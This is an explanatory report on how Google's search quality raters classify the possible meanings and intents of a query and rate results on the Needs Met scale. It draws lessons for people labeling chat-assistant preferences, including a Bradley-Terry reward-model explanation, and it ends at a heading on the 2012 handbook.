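# Dominant, common and minor interpretations: how search quality raters weigh the meanings of a query, and what this offers chat-assistant labeling

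## Search raters, rating tasks and preference labels

Search quality raters are people who judge how well a search engine's results serve its users. Google asks its raters to represent the users of one language and country. Many queries have more than one meaning, so raters often have to estimate what users meant before they can rate a result. Under Google's written method, raters sort a query's possible meanings by how many users are likely to have each in mind, and they take this into account when they rate a result.

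A newer group of workers does a related job for chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. They read a prompt and two or more responses and mark which response is better, and developers train the assistant on those choices. Prompts can be as ambiguous as queries, so this report considers what these workers might learn from search raters.

### The raters

About 16,000 people rated results for Google in November 2023, according to Google's *Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (2023), a short public overview of the program. Roughly 7,000 of them worked in North America, 4,000 in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, 4,000 in Asia and the Pacific, and 1,000 in Latin America. Together they spoke more than 80 languages. A Google blog post from around the end of 2021 gave the number of raters as more than 10,000.

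Outside vendors employ the raters, and each rater must pass a test on the rules. Zyppy's *I Secretly Worked As A Google Search Quality Rater (You Can Too)*, a first-person account on a search-marketing site, describes part-time contract work at about $15 an hour in the United States and a test that the writer failed on the first attempt. The pay figure comes only from that account.

The rules are in Google's *General Guidelines* (2025), a manual of more than 180 pages. This report describes the September 11, 2025 edition. Google once kept the manual confidential but published it after repeated leaks, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2026). Raters must leave their own opinions, preferences, religious beliefs and politics out of their ratings and apply the cultural standards of their locale, which means the language and country whose users they represent. Raters who do not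 know their locale well enough are supposed to tell their employer.

### One rating task

Google assigns a group of raters a sample of searches, perhaps a few hundred, chosen to examine one kind of search or one proposed change to the ranking. Each task has a query and a locale, such as English (US). The query may be typed, spoken or an image from a camera. Some tasks also include the user's location, usually a city or a state. The location matters a lot for [coffee shops near me] but not for [how does gravity work]. Occasionally it changes what the query refers to. In Google's example, [verbena] could mean a popular restaurant or a plant when the user is near Austin, Texas, but it means the plant when the user is in Flint, Michigan.

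The rater first has to understand the query. Some tasks include a link for researching it; for others, the rater searches the web or consults a dictionary or encyclopedia. Google warns raters not to rely on the top results of its own search engine, because a query may have meanings that those results leave out. Raters who relied on them would learn what a query means from Google's ranking and then judge the same ranking by that meaning. A rater who still cannot understand the query releases the task without rating it.

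The rater then judges a result, which has up to two parts. The result block appears on the results page, and the landing page opens when the user clicks a link in the block. An ordinary web result block contains a title, an address and a few lines of text. Users have to click to get what they came for, so the rater judges the landing page. Other blocks hold the content themselves, such as a weather forecast, a calculator or a playable video. The rater judges such a block alone if they expect that most users would not click further. If some or many would, the landing page may also count, and both parts must then be helpful for a high rating.

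The rater judges how helpful and satisfying the result would be for the users who entered that query, and records the judgment on a slider called the Needs Met scale. The scale has five named levels, from Fails to Meet to Fully Meets.

Google's overview gives an example in which a user in Anaheim, California, enters the query [batman] and gets a result about Batman, a city in Turkey. The rater concludes that the user wants the superhero of the comic books and films and chooses Fails to Meet, since hardly any user in the United States would be satisfied. The rating would be the same even if the result described the city accurately and somebody in Anaheim were planning a trip there, because the rater is answering for everyone who enters the query from that place.

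### Page Quality, interpretation and intent

Many tasks have a second slider for Page Quality, which raters set without considering the query. They work out what the landing page is for, check whether it is harmful or deceptive, and then judge how well it achieves its purpose, on a scale from Lowest to Highest. They consider the effort and skill that went into the content, the reputation of the site and the creator, and, most importantly, whether the page deserves trust.

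The two ratings can differ widely for the same result. For the query [how many octaves on a guitar], Google describes a result block that gives the number of octaves on a piano and links to a good page about pianos. The landing page gets a Page Quality rating from slightly above Medium to High, but the result's Needs Met rating is Fails to Meet, because information about pianos is useless to someone asking about guitars.

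Page Quality and Needs Met are not completely separate, though. A page can be so poor that it is unhelpful for any query, although high quality does not help a page that serves the wrong need. For example, an article on the symptoms of dehydration may be exactly what a user searched for, but Google still treats it as unhelpful if its medical information is untrustworthy and could mislead. Gibberish and scams get Fails to Meet for the same reason. Google makes an exception when a user is clearly looking for one particular website. That site can get the top rating however bad it is, because people may search for any website they like.

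Interpretation and user intent are easy to confuse. An interpretation is a possible meaning of the query, such as the computer company or the fruit for [apple]. User intent is what the person is trying to accomplish once the meaning is settled. With [walmart], there is little doubt which company the user means, but one user wants directions to the nearest store, another wants to shop on the website and a third wants news about the business. A result can therefore be about the wrong thing, or be about the right thing but not help the user do what they wanted. Google applies the same Needs Met scale to both problems, and the raters' instructions often mention interpretation and intent together.

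### What Google does with the ratings

Google uses most of the ratings to test changes to its search engine. *Improving Search with rigorous testing* reports 719,326 search quality tests in 2023, along with 124,942 side-by-side experiments. In a side-by-side experiment, the rater sees two sets of results for the same search, with and without a proposed change, and says which is better and why. Google also ran 16,871 live experiments that year. In these, it tries a change on a small share of real users, usually starting at 0.1 percent, and looks at what they click, how quickly, and how often they give up on a search. Engineers and analysts then review the data and decide whether to go ahead with the change.

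Google has said many times that raters do not set the position of any page. Its systems handle far more pages than people could rate, so ranking them by hand would be impossible. In May 2026, John Mueller of Google repeated that the rater guidelines are "not a guide for search ranking". Search Engine Roundtable reported the remark and added that the guidelines do describe the pages Google wants to rank.

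Google also uses ratings to improve its systems, though it mentions this use more briefly. The full manual and the 2023 overview both explain that ratings help by supplying examples of good and bad results. The record of *United States v. Google*, the antitrust case over Google's dominance in search, adds some technical detail. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had unlawfully maintained a monopoly, and he decided on the remedies a year later. The *Memorandum Opinion* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025) describes RankEmbed, a family of deep-learning ranking models that find relevant pages by meaning, even when the query lacks some of the expected words. These models have helped Google most with rare queries.

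RankEmbed's two main sources of data are a portion of 70 days of search logs, which show what users searched for and clicked, and scores from human raters. Google uses the same kind of scores to measure the quality of its ordinary search results. Much of this account comes from the trial testimony of Pandu Nayak, a Google vice president responsible for search. Judge Mehta ordered Google to share the click and query data behind RankEmbed with qualified competitors, but not the raters' scores, which the plaintiffs had conceded Google could keep.

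The court's findings are compatible with Google's public statement that ratings do not "directly" affect ranking, if that wording is read closely. A single score for a single page presumably has no visible effect on where the page appears, but scores in bulk help to train a model that ranks pages. This gives the wording of the guidelines considerable influence. If one rater misjudges what users mean by [mercury], other ratings will probably outweigh the error. But if the guidelines led every rater to misjudge it in the same way, the error would enter both the training data and the measure Google uses to check the outcome. Clicks from live experiments offer some protection, because they come from people searching for something they actually need.

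### Preference labels

In the basic labeling task for a chat assistant, a labeler reads a prompt and two responses, A and B, and chooses the better one. Some projects ask labelers to rank several responses or to say how strongly they prefer one, but these are still judgments that one response is better than another. Judging from how the tasks are designed, this work resembles Google's side-by-side experiment more than the Needs Met slider. One practical advantage of comparisons is that two people may agree that A is better than B even if one would have given A seven points out of ten and the other four.

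A developer needs more than a pile of choices, however, because the assistant will go on to produce responses that nobody has labeled. So the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to give any response a score from which the labelers' choices could be predicted. The usual link between scores and choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons:

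P(A beats B | x) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))]

Here x is the prompt, and A and B are the two responses. The reward model gives response A the score r(x, A) and response B the score r(x, B). The function exp raises the constant e, about 2.718, to the power of the score, which keeps every term positive. P(A beats B | x) is the probability that a labeler who sees both responses to x will choose A. This probability depends only on the gap between the scores. It is 0.5 when the scores are equal, about 0.73 when A leads by one point, and about 0.88 when A leads by two.

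Training adjusts the reward model to make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible under this formula. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labeler's choice. If 70 percent of labelers choose A over B for the same prompt, the average penalty is lowest when A's score exceeds B's by the natural logarithm of 0.7/0.3, or about 0.85. This gap is the same whatever the reason for the split. The labelers may have understood the prompt the same way and differed over style, or they may have understood it in two ways and each chosen the response that fitted their reading.

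In the last step, the developer trains the assistant against the reward model. The assistant writes responses to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers commonly subtract a penalty for moving too far from the assistant's starting point, since otherwise training tends to produce odd responses that score well but that people would dislike. Some methods skip the separate reward model and train the assistant directly on the choices, using the same formula. Either way, a label influences the assistant's answers only through the model it helps to train, much as a single rating does not determine a web page's rank.

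When a request has several meanings, a rater needs to know whose meaning to judge by. The Bradley-Terry formula has a symbol for the prompt but none for what its writer meant. Suppose a prompt reads only "Tell me about mercury", and a labeler must choose between a response about the planet and one about the metal, both accurate and well written. She can go by the meaning that came to her first, guess what most people would want, or look for any signs of what this particular writer was after. Google has at least told its search raters to set their own preferences aside and judge on behalf of the users of a locale.

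## Five classes of interpretation, from dominant to no chance

Raters judge results for other people, so they need a way to describe what those people mean. Google's manual divides a query's possible meanings into five classes, from the meaning most users have in mind to meanings almost nobody intends.

The definitions are in section 12.5 of the September 11, 2025 edition, which was still current on October 2, 2026, according to Rijo's *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (2026) on the marketing news site PPC Land. Google called the September edition a minor update with small clarifications and a few new examples, according to Search Engine Land's *Google updates search quality raters guidelines adding AI Overview examples & YMYL definitions*. The previous edition, from January 2025, changed this part of the manual more. Google's change log for it, reproduced in Search Engine Roundtable's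 *Google Search Quality Raters Guidelines Gain 11 New Pages* (2025), lists expanded guidance on minor interpretations and intents.

### The definitions

A dominant interpretation is what most users mean when they type the query. Google says it should be clear to the rater, especially after a little web research, and that some queries have no dominant interpretation. A common interpretation is what many or some users mean, and a query can have several.

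Google divides the less common meanings, which it calls minor interpretations, into reasonable and unlikely ones. A reasonable one may help fewer users, but it is still worth including in the results because different users may want different things. An unlikely one is possible in theory, but very few users are likely to have it in mind.

A no-chance interpretation is one that almost no user would mean. Results for it feel off-topic even if they match the words of the query.

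Google illustrates the classes with [apple] and [mercury], both for the locale English (US):

| Class | Users who mean it | [apple] | [mercury] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant | Most | Computer company | None |
| Common | Many or some | Fruit; person's name | Planet; chemical element |
| Reasonable minor | Fewer | No example | Insurance company; boat engine company |
| Unlikely minor | Very few | City | British aircraft designed during the Second World War |
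| No chance | Almost none | No example | No example |

Both queries have more meanings than Google shows. Google appears to count the person's name as a common interpretation, which is surprising but may be explained by the singer Fiona Apple. [mercury] has no dominant interpretation, presumably because neither the planet nor the element accounts for most searches.

Google illustrates the no chance class with the query [hot dog], again in English (US). The words could describe an overheated dog, but almost no one who types them is looking for that.

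### Shares of users, in words

Google defines the classes by shares of users but states those shares only in words. It does not say whether "most" starts at 51 percent or at 80, or how many users count as "some". A much older version of the instructions told raters to assign each meaning a rough probability.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 45 percent of the Americans who enter [mercury] mean the planet, 35 percent the element, 12 percent the insurance company and 6 percent the boat engines. The planet and the element are common interpretations on any reading of the definitions. The insurance company is harder to classify, because raters who agree on the figures could still disagree about whether 12 percent is "some users", which would make it a common interpretation, or "fewer users", which would make it a reasonable minor one.

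That disagreement would do little harm, since results for common and reasonable minor interpretations can earn the same ratings. It matters more whether a minor interpretation is reasonable or unlikely. Google defines a reasonable minor interpretation by its usefulness as well as by how many users mean it, so it should be helpful to have among the results. A rater who cannot tell "fewer" users from "very few" can at least ask whether a page of results would be worse without that meaning.

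The boundary between unlikely minor and no chance interpretations is unclear even in Google's own examples. The manual lists a city as an unlikely minor interpretation of [apple]. But in Google's public overview, a result about the Turkish city of Batman is rated Fails to Meet for [batman], which is the rating for no chance interpretations. Both cities share a name with something much more famous, but Batman has several hundred thousand inhabitants, while few Americans know where a city called Apple is. Perhaps users who type [batman] want the superhero even more often than users who type [apple] want the computer company, or perhaps Americans rarely search for Turkish cities. The overview does not name a class, so Google may also have chosen the lowest rating just to keep the example simple. In any case, a rater would have to distinguish "very few" users from "almost no" users, and it is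 hard to see how anyone could do that by reading about the query.

Some dominant interpretations are also more dominant than others. Google says the shopping website is "by far" the dominant interpretation of [amazon], whereas [apple] has at least one meaning besides the computer company that many or some users have in mind. Google also says a dominant interpretation should be clear to a rater after a little research. A meaning that 55 percent of users have in mind might not be, even though it would satisfy the word "most".

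The class can also depend on how finely a rater divides the meanings. "Person's name" covers everybody called Apple. If a rater counted each of these people as a separate meaning, most of them would probably drop to a minor class or lower, even though users were looking for the same things as before. Google's definitions include no rule for how finely to divide meanings.

### How the wording of a query narrows its meaning

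A need can be common even if few people would express it with a particular query. On a hot afternoon, many Americans may worry about an overheated dog, but they are likely to search for heatstroke or ways to cool a dog down, and have little reason to type [hot dog].

Bayes' rule, a basic formula of probability theory, separates how many people want something from how they would ask for it. Google's manual does not use the formula and raters do not calculate anything like it, but it helps to explain several of Google's examples:

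P(m | q) = P(m) × P(q | m) / P(q)

Here q is the query and m is one possible meaning. P(m) is the share of all searches in which the user wants m, whatever words they use. P(q | m) is the probability that a user who wants m types exactly q, and P(q) is the share of all searches that consist of q. The result, P(m | q), is the share of users typing q who mean m. Google's five classes are rough verbal descriptions of P(m | q).

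The same reasoning applies to user intent. Google says that people who enter [is egg salad healthy] want health information, such as the calories and fat in egg salad or whether its usual ingredients are good for them. Google accepts that the user may want a recipe next, but because this query is about health, a recipe without nutritional information does not serve a reasonable minor intent.

Some invented numbers show how much a query's wording can matter. Suppose that in one week 100,000 people want an egg salad recipe and 5,000 want to know whether egg salad is healthy. One in 50,000 of the recipe seekers types [is egg salad healthy], perhaps by picking the wrong suggestion, and so does one in ten of the people with the health question. The query then comes from 2 people who want a recipe and 500 who want health information. Recipe seekers account for only about 0.4 percent of these searches,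 even though they are 20 times as numerous overall.

A single word can rule out an interpretation. When a user in Centralia, Washington, enters [lewis county non emergency number], Google does not accept the county's emergency number as a reasonable minor intent. A page with that number would match every word except "non", but someone who needed an ambulance would probably not have typed that word. Google warns raters that users can become frustrated when results ignore important words.

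A page can also match most of a query's words by coincidence. Someone who searches for [can bears climb mountains] wants to know about the animals. A page about mountain climbing at Bears Ears, a national monument in Utah, shares several of those words but is useless to that person.

Google lists the emergency number, the recipes and the climbing page together as examples of what is not reasonable, but doesn't say whether each is unlikely or has no chance. Climbing at Bears Ears looks like a no chance interpretation. The recipes are less certain, because a few users might welcome one even though they asked about something else.

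### Time and place

An interpretation's class can change over time. In Google's example, a user who searched for [George Bush] in 1994 meant the 41st president, and a user in 2004 meant his son, the 43rd. A user who searched for [iphone] in 2007 wanted the first model, and a user in 2022 wanted the iPhone 13. Google expects the dominant interpretation to keep changing as new models come out.

Raters must therefore judge a query by its meaning at the time of rating. Unless the query indicates otherwise, they assume that users want current information, the most recent model of a product or the latest occurrence of a recurring event. Ratings can therefore go out of date. A page about the iPhone 13 that deserved a high rating for [iphone] in 2022 would deserve a lower one today, even if the page hadn't changed.

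This assumption works well for phones, since most people looking for an iPhone want a recent one. It is less useful for [George Bush] today, because neither President Bush is in office and the father died in 2018. The son is the more recent president, but people also search for historical figures, so both men could be common interpretations. A rater would have to research the query and then judge.

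The locale can change the meaning of an ordinary word. For example, most people who search for [football] in the United States probably mean American football, while most people in Britain mean the game that Americans call soccer. Google's statement about [hot dog] also applies only to English (US).

The user's location can matter even within one country. For users near Austin, [verbena] could mean a restaurant or the plant, and Google does not say which is more likely. For users in Flint, Google leaves out the restaurant because it is not well known outside Austin.

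Google suggests that raters ask whether people in different cities or countries would want different things from the same query. Often they would not, as with [pictures of kittens] or [distance between the earth and the moon]. If the query names a place, raters should go by that place rather than the user's location. Someone in Dallas who enters [New York hotels] wants a hotel in New York.

### From an unfamiliar query to a class

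A rater in the United States might get the query [mercury] and a result about the company that makes boat engines. She has never owned a boat, and the word makes her think of the planet. If she relied on that association, she would probably judge the result off-topic.

Google asks her to research the query first and to look beyond its top results. After a few minutes she learns that the company exists and that people buy its engines.

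She still has to estimate how many of the people who enter [mercury] mean the company, and research is less helpful here. An encyclopedia may list dozens of things called Mercury without indicating how many people search for each. A web search will show that a company is large or that many people write about it, but not what share of [mercury] searches are for that company. Google tells raters to combine research with their own judgment.

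It also tells raters to err on the side of considering interpretations and intents reasonable, because so many people search for so many things. The rater in this example would then treat the boat engine company as a reasonable minor interpretation, as Google does.

Google does not defend this advice at length, but there is a good case for it. A rater who has never heard of a company, singer or village may assume that hardly anyone is looking for it and give a useful result a poor rating. A generous rater will sometimes approve results that almost nobody wants, but can limit these errors by paying attention to the query's wording. There is no serious doubt about what users mean by [hot dog] or [lewis county non emergency number], so the advice to be generous does not justify approving results about an overheated pet or the emergency number.

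Raters release a task if the query still makes no sense to them after research, but not just because it is ambiguous. [mercury] has many meanings, but a rater can understand each of them and judge which are likely. If the query is a string of letters and a search turns up nothing, the rater has no meanings to compare.

### Answering for a locale

Google's rule against personal preferences makes sense because the classes describe how many users have each meaning in mind, and one rater's interests are poor evidence of that. On seeing [mercury], a boater may think of engines and a chemistry teacher may think of the element. If they rated by their first thought, the ratings would depend on who got the task.

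Google reminds its raters that the users in a locale include people of every age, gender, race, religion and political affiliation. So a rater has to consider the needs of teenagers and pensioners, and of people whose interests bore her or whose politics she dislikes. She also has to represent users outside the majority, since the reasonable minor class is for meanings that only a smaller group of users has in mind.

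Raters can set aside their preferences and still use what they know. An American with no interest in sport still knows what most Americans mean by [football], and Google needs that knowledge. A rater who learned English elsewhere and never followed American life might research a query carefully and still misjudge what share of users intend each meaning, which is a good reason to require that raters know their locale.

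The relevant users are the people in the locale who enter the query, and they may differ from the population as a whole. If a pollster asked Americans what "mercury" means, most would probably name the planet or the metal. But people who already know what Mercury is may have no reason to search for it, while a customer of the insurance company may search for its name every time a bill is due. A rater would do better to ask who has a reason to search for the word, since asking only what it brings to mind could lead them to underestimate how many users mean the company.

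### Intents have likelihoods too

A query with one clear meaning can still have several user intents. Nearly all users who enter [harvard] mean the university. Google considers it reasonable that they want to visit the official homepage, get directions, read about the school's history or how to apply, or see news and sports updates. It considers a search for one particular course, such as "The Science and Psychology of Music", fairly unlikely. For [walmart], Google's example of an unlikely intent is to find a news article about the company's charitable donations from 2001.

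In these examples, Google sorts intents only into reasonable and unlikely ones. But when it defines the Needs Met ratings, it uses "dominant," "common" and "reasonable minor" for both interpretations and intents, so raters apply the same classes to both.

Both unlikely intents are more specific than the broad queries. Someone looking for a course on the psychology of music would probably mention music, just as the owner of an overheated dog would mention heatstroke. A user who types only [harvard] probably wants something more general or has not yet decided what to look for.

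A rater cannot judge how specific a need is from the length of the query. Google says that most people who enter [weather] want the current or upcoming temperature and the chance of rain or snow, so it treats the query as a request for a simple fact. It counts the longer query [how do people predict the weather] as broad, because different users may be looking for different things.

Unlike interpretations, several intents can easily apply to one user at once. A user who types [apple] normally means either the company or the fruit, so the shares of users who mean each one should add up to about 100 percent. A prospective student who types [harvard] may want to read about admissions, look at the news and get directions for a visit. If many users are like that, the shares of users with each intent will add up to much more than 100 percent, and two or more intents could each be shared by most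 users.

A result can also be about the dominant interpretation but serve an unlikely intent. The article about Walmart's donations in 2001 is about the company nearly everyone has in mind, and it may be accurate and well written, but a rater still has to treat it as something very few people who type [walmart] are looking for.

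## How an interpretation's likelihood limits the score

Once a rater has decided how likely an interpretation or intent is, she still has to choose a point on the Needs Met slider. Google defines the five levels partly by how helpful the result is and partly by the classes of interpretation:

| Level | Which results get it |
|---|---|
| Fully Meets | The one specific result that the query clearly asks for |
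| Highly Meets | A very helpful result for a dominant, common or reasonable minor interpretation or intent |
| Moderately Meets | A helpful result for any of the same interpretations or intents |
| Slightly Meets | A less helpful result for any of them, or a helpful result for an unlikely minor one |
| Fails to Meet | A result that completely fails the needs of all or almost all users, for example because it is off-topic or addresses a no chance interpretation |

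The slider also has points between the levels, such as Highly Meets+, which Google suggests for some results that come very close to Fully Meets. Google simplified the definitions in November 2023 (Google, 2023), so older editions word them differently.

The difference between Highly Meets and Moderately Meets is how good the result is. For [kristen wiig], the name of an American actress, Google gives Highly Meets to a fan site with more than 50,000 pictures, 300 video clips, interviews and articles. Her official website gets only Moderately Meets, because it has little content and nobody has updated it in years. Both sites are about the person users have in mind. Google says there is nothing wrong with Moderately Meets results, which are generally average to good.

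A result can fall to Slightly Meets even when it is about the right subject. Google's example for [honda odyssey] is a thorough page from a reputable source about the 2010 model, which is out of date for users who want the current one. A result that misses a key part of the query falls further. A page about the 2004 tournament doesn't help someone who enters [australian open mens singles result 2008], so it gets Fails to Meet.

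### The rule as a formula

These definitions imply a rule about likelihood, which Google states only in words. The formula below is the author's summary of it. Let h stand for how helpful a result is to the people who have its interpretation in mind: 0 if it is useless to them, 1 if it is less helpful, 2 if it is helpful and 3 if it is very helpful. Number the levels in the same way, from 0 for Fails to Meet to 3 for Highly Meets. Then:

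- score = h, if the interpretation is dominant, common or reasonable minor
- score = min(h, 1), if the interpretation is an unlikely minor one
- score = 0, if it is a no chance interpretation

The expression min(h, 1) is the smaller of h and 1, so a result for an unlikely interpretation cannot be rated above Slightly Meets. The numbers only rank the levels; Google does not say that a Highly Meets result is worth three times as much as a Slightly Meets one. The formula does not cover Fully Meets, which has its own conditions, or the separate rules for harmful and pornographic results.

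The second line goes slightly beyond Google's definition, which mentions only helpful results for unlikely interpretations. One of Google's examples shows how to rate a less helpful one. For [ibm], a block of images of the company's logo gets Slightly Meets, although Google calls it "not a very helpful result for an unlikely minor intent".

The share of users who intend an interpretation affects the score only by determining which line of the formula applies. A different rule might multiply helpfulness by that share, so that any drop in the share lowered the score. The table compares the two rules for [mercury], using the invented shares from the previous section plus 0.1% for the British aircraft. Every page in the table is very helpful to the people who want it.

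| Meaning of [mercury] | Invented share of users | Score under Google's rule | Share × 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planet | 45% | 3 (Highly Meets) | 1.35 |
| Chemical element | 35% | 3 (Highly Meets) | 1.05 |
| Insurance company | 12% | 3 (Highly Meets) | 0.36 |
| Boat engine company | 6% | 3 (Highly Meets) | 0.18 |
| British aircraft | 0.1% | 1 (Slightly Meets) | 0.003 |

Multiplication would give a poor page about the planet (h = 1) a score of 0.45, higher than the best possible page about the insurance company. Google's rule instead rates that insurance page two levels above the poor planet page.

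Google's rule also requires less precise estimates from the rater. She could put the planet's share at 20 percent instead of 45 and the score would be the same. Her estimate matters a great deal at the boundary between reasonable and unlikely, though. If she wrongly decides that the boat engine company is an unlikely interpretation, a very helpful page about it drops from Highly Meets to Slightly Meets. A helpful page drops one level, and a less helpful page stays at Slightly Meets. The mistake therefore lowers the scores of the best pages most, which is another argument for Google's advice to err on the side of considering interpretations reasonable.

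At the next boundary down, between unlikely and no chance, a mistake can cost only one level.

### Fully Meets

Highly Meets is the best rating available for most queries. Fully Meets requires a query whose meaning and intent are specific and unambiguous. All or almost all users in the locale and location must be looking for one specific result, which may be a website, a page or a simple fact, and all or almost all of them must be completely satisfied with it. Google asks raters to use this rating conservatively and choose a lower one when in doubt.

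Amazon's website gets a Fully Meets rating for the query [amazon]. The word has other meanings, such as the river, but almost everybody who types it wants the website.

No result can get Fully Meets for the query [ada], because none of its meanings is dominant. Google lists three common interpretations in the United States: the Americans with Disabilities Act, the American Dental Association and the American Diabetes Association. Each has an official homepage that could be just what a particular user wants, and a very helpful homepage can still get Highly Meets.

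Fully Meets requires more than a dominant interpretation, though Google might seem to suggest otherwise when it explains the [ada] rating by the lack of one. An interpretation is dominant if *most* users mean it, but Fully Meets requires *all or almost all* users to want the same result. For example, the computer company is the dominant interpretation of [apple], but Google also counts the fruit as a common one. Read strictly, the definition would limit even the company's homepage to Highly Meets, though Google does not rate that result.

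A result can also fall short of Fully Meets because users who enter the same query want different things. Google says most users who enter [trader joes], the name of a grocery chain, in Charlotte, North Carolina, probably want either to visit a nearby store or to go to the website. A block that lists all three stores in the Charlotte area gets Highly Meets, because people who want to see promotions would need another result. The official website also gets Highly Meets, because people who want to visit a store would have to do some work to find one.

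The same division exists for [target], since the chain has both stores and a shopping website. If the user types [target website] instead, the extra word makes the intent clear and the website gets Fully Meets. For [amazon], the website gets Fully Meets without the extra word, presumably because people think of Amazon as a place to shop online.

Even when everybody wants the same fact, a result's rating can depend on how it presents that fact. For [what country is mount fuji in], a block that prominently displays the correct answer gets Fully Meets, while an ordinary web result that leads to a page with the answer and a lot of other information about the mountain gets Highly Meets. Raters also have to check such facts before they use the top rating, and a wrong answer gets Fails to Meet. Google applies this even to phone numbers, since a result with the wrong customer service number for Air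 Canada is useless to someone who wants to call the airline.

### The ceiling for unlikely interpretations

Google rates a page about the 1984 film "Hot Dog", which it describes as obscure, as Slightly Meets for the query [hot dog]. The page has good content, but most people who type those words want information about the food, perhaps a recipe or nutrition facts. Better writing or more photographs would not raise the score, because the film is an unlikely minor interpretation.

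The limit applies to the page only for that query. If someone searched for the film by its title and year, the meaning would be clear, and the same page could get Highly Meets. Google says more generally that a result that gets Slightly Meets for one query may get Highly Meets for another.

Because of the ceiling, an excellent page about the film and a mediocre one would both get Slightly Meets for [hot dog], so the ratings cannot show which is better. That is a small loss if hardly anyone wants the film, and ratings for more specific queries can distinguish the two pages. The same rating can also reflect different problems. The outdated page about the Honda Odyssey has the right subject, while the good page about the film has the wrong subject for nearly everyone, yet both get Slightly Meets. Someone who saw only the scores could not tell whether to look for a newer page or a different meaning.

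The ceiling also applies to unlikely intents. For the query [chase] from a user in Kansas City, Missouri, Google rates a dictionary entry Slightly Meets, though the entry may define the word perfectly well. Most users want the Chase bank website or a nearby branch, and very few want a definition of such a common word.

Dictionary entries can score higher when more people are likely to need them. Google's example is [obsequious], a word that American students often see in secondary school and on college entrance exams. Many users who type it may want a definition, so Google considers the dictionary result helpful. The rater must judge who is likely to look up each word, because the dictionary's quality doesn't change with the word.

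### The floor for no chance interpretations

A no chance interpretation gets Fails to Meet, however good the page is. Google gives this rating to a result about the Turkish city of Batman for the query [batman], though the full manual says only that it is "extremely unlikely (potentially a no chance interpretation)" that the user wants the city. If the city were classed as an unlikely minor interpretation instead, a helpful page about it would normally get Slightly Meets.

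Two other examples have the same difficulty. For [amazon], entered in Austin, Texas, Google gives Fails to Meet to a result that explains how to visit or call a corporate office. Its reason is that "very, very few people" ever go to one, and it also uses "very few" to describe the users who mean an unlikely minor interpretation. For [mike], entered in Eustis, Florida, Google gives the lowest rating to a block about two local businesses with Mike in their names, and says users are very unlikely to want them.

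In the Amazon example, Google also considers that someone with an interview at the office would get directions from a person at the company or type a more specific query. That is a good reason to think almost nobody who types only [amazon] wants the office. But someone looking for the film "Hot Dog" could also add a word to the query, and Google puts the film one level higher. The two examples are consistent only if a few people search for the film by its title alone.

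Raters cannot settle such cases by applying the definition of Fails to Meet literally. It covers results that completely fail the needs of all or almost all users. A page about an obscure film surely does that for people who type [hot dog], yet Google gives it Slightly Meets. A good page about boat engines might leave more than nine in ten users of [mercury] without what they wanted, and it can still get Highly Meets. Raters therefore have to decide how likely the interpretation is before they ask how many users the result would fail. Otherwise they would give the lowest rating to results for minor interpretations that Google treats more generously.

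### Why pages for different meanings can tie

Google tells raters to give Highly Meets to very helpful results for any reasonable interpretation or intent, including minor ones. So a very helpful page about the boat engine company gets the same rating as one about the planet, even though more than seven times as many users want the planet under the invented shares above.

The score need not match the number of people a page will help, because a search engine usually shows many results. Google's 2023 overview says that search engines must provide a diverse set of high-quality results. When the results already include nine good links about the planet, a tenth adds little for the users who want it, but a first link about boat engines helps people who had nothing.

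The ratings should at least not discourage such a choice. Search engineers see the ratings in aggregate. Rijo reports Pandu Nayak's testimony that Google combines the ratings of individual results into a score for each query, then combines the query scores into a measure called information satisfaction, which runs from 0 to 100. Suppose, for simplicity, that a query's score is the plain average of ten results. If an engineer replaces the tenth very helpful page about the planet with a very helpful page about the boat engine company, the average stays at 3 under the formula above. If raters multiplied each rating by the interpretation's share, the average would fall from 1.35 to about 1.23, and the change would look like a mistake.

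Because the two pages tie, however, an engineer who replaces one of ten planet pages with the engine page doesn't raise the average score. The value of variety has to come from a judgment of the whole list. The two scores also leave out the fact that more people want the planet, which is still useful for deciding which page to put first.

Results for different intents can tie for the same reason. When users search for [avatar] and mean the film, very helpful results with reviews, the cast or ways to watch it can all get a Highly Meets rating.

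### Where Google's explanations still count users

Some of Google's explanations refer to what most users want even where the rule does not seem to require it. In its rating examples, Google treats a restaurant as a more likely meaning of [verbena] in Austin, Texas, than the plant. It rates a result about the restaurant Highly Meets because the result satisfies "the most likely user need", though under the rule the restaurant would only have to be a reasonable need. Google says that some users may want the plant, so an equally helpful page about the plant should get the same rating.

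The explanation for [chase] is easier to reconcile with the rule. Google says the dictionary entry is "not a helpful result for most people", but also that very few people want a definition, which is enough to apply the ceiling.

The rating for [cafeteria] is harder to explain. For a user in Eugene, Oregon, Google considers an in-depth encyclopedia article on cafeterias not very helpful, because most users want a place to eat. Google doesn't say how it classifies the intent to learn about cafeterias. If hardly anyone has that intent, the ceiling explains the rating. But if it is a reasonable minor intent, the article might be very helpful to the people who have it, and what most users want should not lower its score.

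The difficulty is that "helpful" can mean helpful to the people who have a certain need or to everyone who enters the query. The formula uses the first meaning. If raters used the second, they would take the number of users into account twice, once in classifying the interpretation and again in judging the page, and few results for minor interpretations would reach Highly Meets. Google's instruction to give that rating to very helpful results for reasonable minor interpretations makes sense only with the first meaning.

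Even within a single interpretation, the number of people a result would help can affect its rating. For [allergy symptoms], Google gives Slightly Meets to a news article about falling leaves as a cause of allergies. The article is on the right subject, but it lists only some seasonal symptoms, leaves out food allergies and other common problems, and is not a medical resource. Google adds that few people would probably find it very helpful.

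Google's example of a search for [micheal jordan], with that spelling, is the hardest to fit into the formula. Many people spell their name this way, and Google says that helpful results for the more prominent ones should get higher ratings than helpful results for the less prominent ones. The formula would allow both to get the same rating. The example and the formula are consistent if the less prominent men are unlikely interpretations, because their pages could then score no higher than Slightly Meets. If several of the men are reasonable interpretations, a rater has to choose between giving equally helpful pages the same score and favoring the better-known man.

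## How earlier editions scored less likely interpretations

Google now lets an excellent page about an insurance company score as high for [mercury] as one about the planet. In older editions of the manual, a page usually scored lower when few users wanted the meaning it covered, even if it was exactly what those few were looking for. The older editions also show which of today's five classes are old and which are recent.

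### The 2012 handbook

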